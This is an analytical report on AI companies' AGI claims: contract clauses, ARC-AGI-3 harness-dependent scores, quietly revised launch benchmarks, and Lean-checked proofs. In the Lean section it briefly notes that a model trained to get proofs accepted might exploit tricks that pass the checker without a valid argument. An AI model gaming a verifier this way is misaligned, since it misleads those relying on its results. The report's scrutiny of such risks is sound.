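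The law thus makes it risky for companies to make claims that outsiders could check. A claim such as "Astra does accounts better than 80% of accountants" could draw FTC scrutiny, but there is almost no risk in talking about "the AGI era". This may be one reason OpenAI did not mention AGI in its written launch announcement, which came three months after it filed to sell shares. Legal risk cannot fully explain the omission, because securities law also applies to remarks at a press briefing, where Brockman was much bolder.

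### What a signature reveals about belief

Contracts can show what companies were willing to pay for, but it is hard to infer from the terms what they believed. Microsoft was privately sceptical in early 2018. Harry Shum, who led its AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Nadella had heard that Musk thought OpenAI was on the verge of one, but could not tell what research OpenAI was doing, according to an email that TechCentral.ie quotes from the trial.

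A year and a half later Microsoft signed a contract with an AGI clause, which it could accept without expecting AGI. The emails suggest that it had more ordinary reasons for signing than a sudden belief in AGI. Kevin Scott, its technology chief, had become "very, very worried" about how far Google was ahead in training models, and he and Nadella had decided that OpenAI's work on language models was more promising than the alternatives.

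OpenAI's behaviour under the October 2025 terms is more revealing. That winter Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much, according to Reuters. If he had declared this formally and the panel had agreed, OpenAI could have stopped incurring costs of more than $4 billion a year. But OpenAI made no public declaration, and in February the two companies announced that the process was unchanged. OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a fight with a partner whose cloud it needed. A simpler explanation is that Altman did not think OpenAI's models would pass the contract's test.

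The April 2026 terms are harder to interpret. Altman had recently told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was not making new deals that stopped when it arrived. But OpenAI gave up its right to stop paying Microsoft once AGI came, a right that would have been valuable if AGI was near. For example, if OpenAI expected to pay $5 billion a year and saw a 50% chance that the panel would verify AGI by the end of 2027, avoiding three years of payments would have been worth $7.5 billion on average. In return, OpenAI got a cap on its total payments and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider. Since the size of the cap is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether someone who firmly expected AGI would have accepted the trade.

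Private emails are better evidence of what people believed, especially when the writers risked something by being candid. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that they feared an "AGI dictatorship". Musk was OpenAI's most important donor, and he replied that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. They would hardly have risked his funding over a technology they privately considered a fantasy, so the email shows that they took AGI seriously, though not that they thought it was close.

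Altman was less certain the following year. In the email that accompanied the term sheet, he told Musk that he did not plan to take any shares, but might want some if it turned out that they "weren't going to build AGI but were going to build something valuable". These emails give an incomplete picture, because Musk's side selected the exhibits in GeekWire's account to support his case.

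## Launch scores and independent reruns

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize had run the model itself and published its results the same day, in enough detail for outsiders to work out what the 99.9% means.

### How the games are scored

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so general knowledge helps little. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

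ARC Prize publishes 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps the other 110 secret. It uses 55 of the secret games to test companies' models and 55 for a competition. Official scores use only the secret games.

The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model finishes it in *a* moves, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

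ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* illustrates this with a baseline of 10 moves. A model that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. (The equation in the technical paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text agrees with the methodology page.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games and cannot exceed 100%.

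Astra's best score in ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by playing as efficiently as people but often getting stuck near the end of a game. ARC Prize counts only moves, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. It stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of moves on a level, but by then the model could score at most 4% on that level.

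### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, all seeing it for the first time. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, but was changed to the median player because the old rule made luck too important.

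ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game. A typical person would not finish them all. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and the secret games are harder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the players' records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits if the human score looks low, but its estimate fits the completion rate.

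A player who scores 100% never gets stuck and plays every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it. Even Astra's lower score, 62.7% on the harder games, is therefore probably better than the average tester would manage.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses, at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory features.

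| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

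OpenAI had described two problems with the standard harness in July, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. The harness threw away the model's hidden reasoning after each move, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest part. OpenAI's two memory features address these problems.

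A chess player in the standard harness would have to work out the position again on every turn from a score sheet with a few notes. In a long game, the player would also lose the first page of the score sheet.

Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. At that setting the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

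Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but the model also mattered. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two memory features, even though it was playing the easier public games. The headline these results prompted, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), therefore goes too far.

### A comparison that mixed two conditions

OpenAI's launch page shows Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score comes from the harness with OpenAI's memory features, and Sol's comes from the standard one. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with two changed settings, but it does not say that Sol's score comes from a run without them. Constantin reports that the comparison spread widely, including in The Next Web's own launch coverage.

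In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's settings don't allow an equally direct comparison, because the company tested Sol with them only on the public games. There, they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a factor of about 2.9. If they had raised its score on the secret games by the same factor, Sol would have scored about 22%, against Astra's 99.9%.

Astra is far better than Sol on either comparison, so OpenAI did not need the mixed one to show an improvement. In September it measured Astra's improvement from Sol's 7.8%, although it had published an article in July arguing that this figure understated what Sol could do.

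### Which score is fairer?

ARC Prize's original policy would have ruled out the 99.9% score. In the spring it said that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning software beyond a minimal shared interface. It had already seen custom software produce misleading results. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but the harness's designers had in effect contributed some of their own intelligence to that result. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

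In response to OpenAI's July article, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that harnesses built for the benchmark were still off limits but that general settings "that are available to all API users" were fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (An API lets developers' programs use a model.) Chollet acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, and thought this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

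There is a good case for the higher score. OpenAI uses the two memory features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, and trains its models to work with them, so the adapter is closer to what customers get. It also seems closer to what ARC Prize's human testers had, since they could remember their earlier thinking from one move to the next. The adapter gives Astra no extra information about the games.

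ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where the model has to decide for itself what to write down. That is a reason to keep the harness, as is the fair comparison it allows between companies. But for judging whether OpenAI has built a system with general abilities, Astra's higher score is more relevant than the 62.7% from the standard harness, because memory is part of the system.

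ARC Prize's competition shows how much more custom software can do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used a freely available model and ran on a single graphics card without internet access. It reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Its agents tested ideas about each game in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. The score is higher than Astra's 62.7%, but the two systems took the test under different conditions, and hardly anyone would conclude that the smaller model is more general. The entry's software was designed for these games, and Chollet's rule excludes such software from the official scores.

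### A step change, but not AGI

Before the benchmark's launch in March 2026, ARC Prize expected models to need many more moves than people even after learning to finish the games. But Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, on average, when run in the adapter at max effort. It beat the baseline on 96% of levels in that run and scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a different run. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

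Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a compact shorthand for the games to record where objects were, how they interacted and what it planned to do next. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise. In a separate test that let the model run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

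The 99.9% run was efficient in moves, but it cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls the result a step change because Astra worked out unfamiliar rules from less experience than people needed. Its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with its earlier statements, though it may look like moving the goalposts. ARC Prize had said in advance that success on such closed games would not prove AGI. When it published its data on human players, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." The gap with human players closed a few months later, at least in the adapter. ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers *any* skill a human can acquire, so a system that can't learn simple games as efficiently as people fails it, while one that can has passed on only one kind of skill.

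Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks of coloured puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 received one of these puzzles as a grid of numbers, with no mention of colours, but in its reasoning it matched the numbers to the correct colours. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation less useful. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target the benchmark, but that statement is about the harness, not Astra's training.

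### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 99.9% in September. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the leading models' scores in both harnesses.

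| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list, which gives one score per model. This is presumably the adapter score, since it is much higher than the standard score.

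The order of the companies depends on the harness. When models use their providers' own features, OpenAI leads, but by so little that the benchmark no longer separates the best models. In the standard harness, Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI by 11 points and of Google by more than 30. Readers of ARC Prize's list can easily repeat the mistake made on OpenAI's launch page by comparing GPT-5.6's 7.78% with GPT-6's 99.95%, since the two scores come from different conditions.

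The team Tufa Labs won the competition's ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, the ability Demis Hassabis also thinks they lack.

### Scores that changed after launch

OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, took it down, and later restored it with some different scores. The summary attached to Constantin's article implies that ARC Prize revised five metrics, but the article itself attributes the changes to OpenAI. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) confirms that OpenAI changed the scores. Forlini compared archived copies of the page, and OpenAI told her that it had "made fixes" and had taken the page down for a reason unrelated to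 the scores.

| Score | First version | Revised version | Launch page now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
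| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Some of the changes favoured Astra, especially the halved hallucination rate and the lower mathematics score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Others favoured Anthropic or OpenAI's older model. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run. That could explain most of the changes in the table, but not the fall of nearly ten points in Fable 5.1's score. OpenAI raised that score to 83% by the next day and later restored it in full.

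The mixture of changes looks more like late corrections from several teams than a plan to mislead. Still, the more flattering hallucination and mathematics scores were online during the first hours that most people could open the page. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such updates are common just before a launch and that companies should report what they changed about the test.

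A change to the ARC-AGI-3 score is easier to explain. Astra scored 98.6% in the draft that journalists received before the launch and 99.9% in the published version. The first figure matches ARC Prize's result for the adapter at max effort, and the second matches the run at high effort. OpenAI says on the page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it may have replaced the score at the highest effort setting with the highest score at any setting.

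### The best of several runs

Choosing the highest of several scores tends to overstate a model's ability, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. The effect is small in the adapter, where Astra's six scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%. High effort scored higher than max effort there, which suggests that chance accounts for about a percentage point. The choice matters much more on a test where results vary widely between runs.

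Outsiders can allow for this only if they know the number of runs and the size of the test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra does not even give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

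Scores that allow several attempts can also hide unreliability. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The second figure is useful to someone who can check each answer and try again, but someone who can't would want to know how often Astra succeeds every time. If each attempt is independent of the others, the two figures imply that Astra would solve only about 61% to 74% of the tasks on all four attempts.

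A company can also report a score for a version that customers never get. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's first benchmark within the usual spending limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At the time, GPT-4o had reached only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public examples, and that it later released a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested.

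Meta faced a more serious accusation in 2025, when reports said it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version. Meta denied this, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. OpenAI's temporary 11.5% score for GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar but smaller fault, because it came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

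### Who can test a model before launch

ARC Prize could publish its results on launch day only because OpenAI had given it early access to Astra. Usefully, neither can produce the score alone, since ARC Prize controls the secret games and OpenAI controls the model. But OpenAI can choose which outside groups get early access. On September 3 it released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. Most researchers therefore could not check any of the launch scores while Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" was in the headlines.

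Reruns are also expensive. The costs ARC Prize lists for its 12 runs of Astra on a single benchmark total almost $360,000. A university group could afford the cheapest run, at $17,332, but perhaps not the full set that revealed how much the harness mattered.

Governments have more money but limited powers before a launch. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and that the framework behind it explicitly excludes any power of "preclearance", or approval before release. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, but only once the model is on the market.

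## Demonstrations and discoveries that outsiders checked

Rerunning one benchmark on GPT-6 Astra cost ARC Prize thousands of dollars, and doing so before the launch also required OpenAI's permission. A mathematical proof is easier for outsiders to test because they don't need access to the model or need to know how it found the proof. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced solutions to several well-known open problems, and said in each case that they had a proof of the main result in a form that a computer can check.

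### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, but this can take experts months, and they can still miss a mistake. Both companies used Lean, a proof-checking program. A Lean proof consists of the theorem, written in a formal language, and a derivation so detailed that every step applies a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Lean's core program, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the derivation if any step does not follow.

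For example, the sum of two even numbers is even, because if *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). A Lean version has to define "even" and justify the last equation from the rules of arithmetic. If the last expression were 2(*a* + *b* + 1) instead, the kernel would reject the proof, regardless of who wrote it.

Finding a proof can take exceptional mathematical talent or a lot of computing power, but a computer can check a proof written in Lean mechanically. Someone who distrusts OpenAI can download the files, run the checker, and get the same result as OpenAI's staff.

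People can still cheat or make honest mistakes in Lean. An author can use the command "sorry" to skip part of a proof, or add a false axiom. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that it is also easy to write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis", and prove it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking, each harder to fool than the one before.

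| Check | What it catches | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Gaps in the proof of the theorem itself | The files that the proof builds on |
| List of axioms used | Gaps and added assumptions anywhere in the proof | That the authors of those files were honest |
| Replay of the stored proof | Some software bugs, and code that slips in unchecked theorems | That nobody has attacked the checker or changed what the statement means |
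| Comparison with a statement the reader supplies | Deliberate deception | The reader's statement, the checking software and Lean's logic |

The reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, along with code written to mislead. This is sensible because a model trained to get proofs accepted might find a trick that works without a valid argument. The last check in the table is therefore the right one for the companies' results.

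Even then, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says. The kernel could also contain an error. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) describes a project to verify Lean's kernel. The project found a bug that threatened the kernel's soundness, its guarantee never to accept a false theorem, and Lean's developers have fixed it. One protection is to run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else, because a false proof would then have to get past both programs.

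### Seventeen million lines

The most thorough public check so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, a model made by a rival company, Anthropic. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

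Outsiders had checked the proof by the next day, although no referee could have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how. Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

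Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check on the university's computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

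On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician shared Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand in the ordinary way. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Readers of an ordinary draft can never be sure they have found every mistake.

The checkers established that the hypothesis is true, but not why. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page guide to the argument with help from three companies' models. The guide's second version still reduces the central inequality to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove, although the Lean code contains a complete proof.

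### An exotic sphere

Two weeks later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any four-dimensional space with the same overall shape as a sphere also matches one in a stricter, "smooth" sense.

Two spaces have the same topology if one can match their points continuously in both directions. A smooth matching must also have no sharp corners or infinite slopes in either direction. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. It matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but the reverse function, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero, so this matching is not smooth. Matching each number to itself, however, is smooth. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's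 model had to find a space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere and show that no matching between the two is smooth.

Nobody can test every matching, so mathematicians use invariants, which are quantities that must be equal for any two spaces that match smoothly. If the invariants differ, no smooth matching exists. OpenAI's papers reach the result in two ways, one using an invariant from knot theory and the other using equations from physics that describe objects called monopoles.

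Outsiders could download all six papers and a Lean proof of the central result. In *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026), the group Go Check Yourself confirmed that the main formal statement is a straightforward negation of the smooth 4D Poincaré conjecture, adapted from Mathlib. It searched 327,902 lines in 1,931 files and found no skipped steps or added axioms. GeekRadar, citing a public record of a full build, reports that Lean accepted the proof and that the proof uses only the standard axioms.

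The Lean proof follows the monopole route and shows that at least one exotic sphere exists. One counterexample is enough to disprove a statement about all such spaces. The Lean proof does not cover the papers' other results, such as the existence of infinitely many exotic spheres.

Kim Morrison, who helped to develop the knot-theory method, was delighted that the model had used it, but noticed that this route had no Lean proof. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that it might therefore be nonsense. Morrison then started a public project to write the missing proof and invited readers to use their own AI systems to work on it.

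OpenAI's written description was cautious, as its launch page for Astra had been. OpenAI called the papers raw research output and marked the Lean files "unchecked". It also warned that results without a formal proof might contain problems, and said it had not run the Lean checks when it added the files to its public collection, according to DoNews' *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). Skipping checks before an announcement matters much less for a Lean proof than for a new product, where it would look careless, because outsiders can run the Lean checks themselves.

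### A theorem whose code came later

Two days before OpenAI published its papers, Google DeepMind published two on a problem in number theory. An imaginary quadratic field is a number system made by adding the square root of a negative whole number to the ordinary fractions. In some of these systems, factorisation is not unique. With the square root of −5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A finite set called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails.

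In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra published predictions about what class groups look like on average. Google DeepMind proved one of them, that the average size of a part of the class group called the 5-torsion is exactly 2. The size of this part is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). If only the sizes 1 and 5 occurred, the 5-torsion would have size 5 for a quarter of the fields, since ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2. The second paper implies that the size of the class group is divisible by three for a positive proportion of quadratic fields.

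Cogentic, a system of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, found the proofs with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Google DeepMind reported that Lean had verified the main theorems of both papers without extra axioms.

Outsiders could read the papers, which total 261 pages, but could not yet repeat the Lean check. Google DeepMind wrote on its page that the code would "be added here soon", but it was still missing on December 5, according to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Without the files, readers can't see exactly which formal statements the computer checked. They also have to rely on Google DeepMind's word, when the main advantage of a machine-checked proof is that they don't have to rely on whoever announces it.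 Google DeepMind can fix this by uploading the files, which wouldn't reveal anything about how its model works.

Some coverage claimed more than the papers did. Faisal credits the agents in the introduction with proving "the 1984 Cohen–Lenstra conjecture", although Cohen and Lenstra made a family of predictions and several remain open.

### A proven result with a disputed origin

On September 8, 2026, five days after Brockman's "AGI era" briefing, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that they can predict infinite speed at some point in a fluid, which is impossible in a real fluid. The problem was only the second to be solved of the seven Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

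Lean certified the proof, but mathematicians argued about where its idea came from. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Tristan Buckmaster said he and Alpöge had just used a method to solve a related problem about the simpler Euler equations. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress within the previous week and then applied the same method to Navier–Stokes.

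Sébastien Bubeck, who led the "sparks" paper at Microsoft and now works at OpenAI, denied this. He said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, and that "we did not use their prompt or models or proof". But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, and Bubeck said the model had developed it over the weekend, which by Buckmaster's account was after the news had reached OpenAI. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach, so the model could also have started from their published work.

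A proof checker cannot settle this, because a Lean file contains the steps of an argument but not how anyone thought of them. OpenAI's dated prompts and records of the model's runs would be much better evidence. The dispute affects claims about AGI as well as the mathematicians' reputations. If a person at OpenAI suggested the method, the proof is just as correct, but it is weaker evidence that the model can invent methods itself.

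### Claims that no program can check

A proof checker can verify very few of the companies' claims. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, scored far higher than doctors on a medical journal's difficult cases, but both scores depend on how the test was designed. If the doctors could not consult colleagues or look anything up, their score would understate how well they do at work. The journal's cases also differ from those in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have something common and a system that looks for rare diseases might order unnecessary tests. An outsider therefore has to judge whether the comparison was fair, and two competent doctors could disagree.

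A company that wants people to believe its claims about work or medicine can still imitate some of what Lean does by stating the exact claim before the test, publishing the materials, and letting someone else repeat the test without its help.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

The three results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from a field in which outsiders can expose a false claim within a day. This gives the companies an unusually strong reason to check their claims before announcing them, so the results do not show that the companies' claims are usually true.

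A collection of failures would be just as misleading. Suppose AI companies made 1,000 claims about their models in a year and exaggerated 50 of them. If journalists investigated 20, choosing mostly suspicious ones, they might find 10 exaggerations. Their readers could easily conclude that companies exaggerate half their claims, when the true rate was 5%.

To measure the rate, a researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a claim, list every claim a company made in a given period, and check a random sample. The sample would include many routine claims about speed and price that nobody has investigated. The researcher would also need a category for claims too vague to check, such as "Welcome to the AGI era".

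The same problem affects claims about the models' mathematical ability. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres summarises. To judge how often the model succeeds, readers also need to know how many problems it tried.

### From a theorem to general ability

The best argument for treating these proofs as evidence of AGI is their variety. OpenAI's models have solved problems about fluids and four-dimensional spaces, and have found new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. The sphere-packing result was one of a batch that an internal version of Astra produced in the summer. OpenAI said that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The same model then translated each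 argument into Lean, a demanding programming task.

These results also weaken Demis Hassabis's complaint that AI systems do not invent, but they don't remove it, because people had already posed the questions and Hassabis wants a system that forms its own hypotheses. For the exotic spheres, one of the model's two routes followed a programme that Morrison and others had laid out, though mathematicians had known about that programme for years and none had managed to finish it.

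But all of these results are in mathematics. Mathematics counts for 10% of the ten-ability score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, and proving a famous theorem can't earn more than that. The Charter's standard is broader still, because it concerns economically valuable work and very few people prove theorems for a living.

Mathematics also suits AI systems because proofs can be checked automatically, unlike most work. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 of every 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker will pick out the correct proof. A model that gave good legal advice 1 time in 100 would be useless, because only someone who already knew the law could tell which advice to follow. A correct proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the model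 would be in a job without a checker.

A proof also does not show what else the model that produced it can do. OpenAI has not named the model that disproved the Poincaré conjecture, and the public cannot ask it to do a company's accounts or learn a new game. It may be able to do both, but someone would have to test it to find out.

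## Tests on economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't specify how to count work. Wages are a natural unit because they measure what employers will pay for each kind of work.

### The Charter as a calculation

Imagine dividing all paid work into tasks. For each task, let *w* be the wages that people earn from it in a year, and let *a* be 1 if an AI system does the task better than people and 0 if it does not. Then:

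AI's share of work = sum of (*w* × *a*) / sum of *w*

The system meets the Charter's definition if this share is more than half. Whether it does depends heavily on which work counts and what "better" means, as the table shows for an invented economy with five occupations. The last column includes only work that the AI also gets right at least 99 times in 100.

| Occupation | Yearly wages | Work the AI does better on average | Work it also does reliably |
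|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | $15 billion | 80% | 40% |
| Programmers | $20 billion | 90% | 60% |
| Lawyers | $15 billion | 60% | 20% |
| Nurses | $30 billion | 20% | 10% |
| Builders | $20 billion | 0% | 0% |

The accountants, programmers and lawyers earn $50 billion in total, and the AI does better on $39 billion of their work, or 78%. A company that counted only these desk jobs could announce AGI. If nurses and builders also count, the AI does better on $45 billion out of $100 billion, or 45%, and falls short. If only desk jobs count but the work has to be reliable, its share is 42%, which also falls short. If all the jobs count and the work has to be reliable, its share is 24%.

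The Charter's wording supports the stricter versions. It makes no exception for physical work, which Altman named in July as something OpenAI's best model could not do on its own. "Highly autonomous" also implies reliability, since somebody has to check every report if one in ten contains a serious mistake.

The weights can also mislead. If AI made programming so cheap that programmers' total wages halved, the AI's share of desk work would fall from 78% to 75%, even though the AI had not become any worse. A tester could avoid this by using the wages of a fixed year, such as 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter.

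### Documents that experts compare

The published studies each measure part of this calculation. OpenAI's own benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers the widest range of occupations. It covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, and includes the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total and consist mostly of digital work. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

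In one task, the model takes the role of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a possible customer, using a spreadsheet of prices and finding international standards online. For 220 of the tasks, another expert in the same occupation compares a professional's work with a model's, without labels, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

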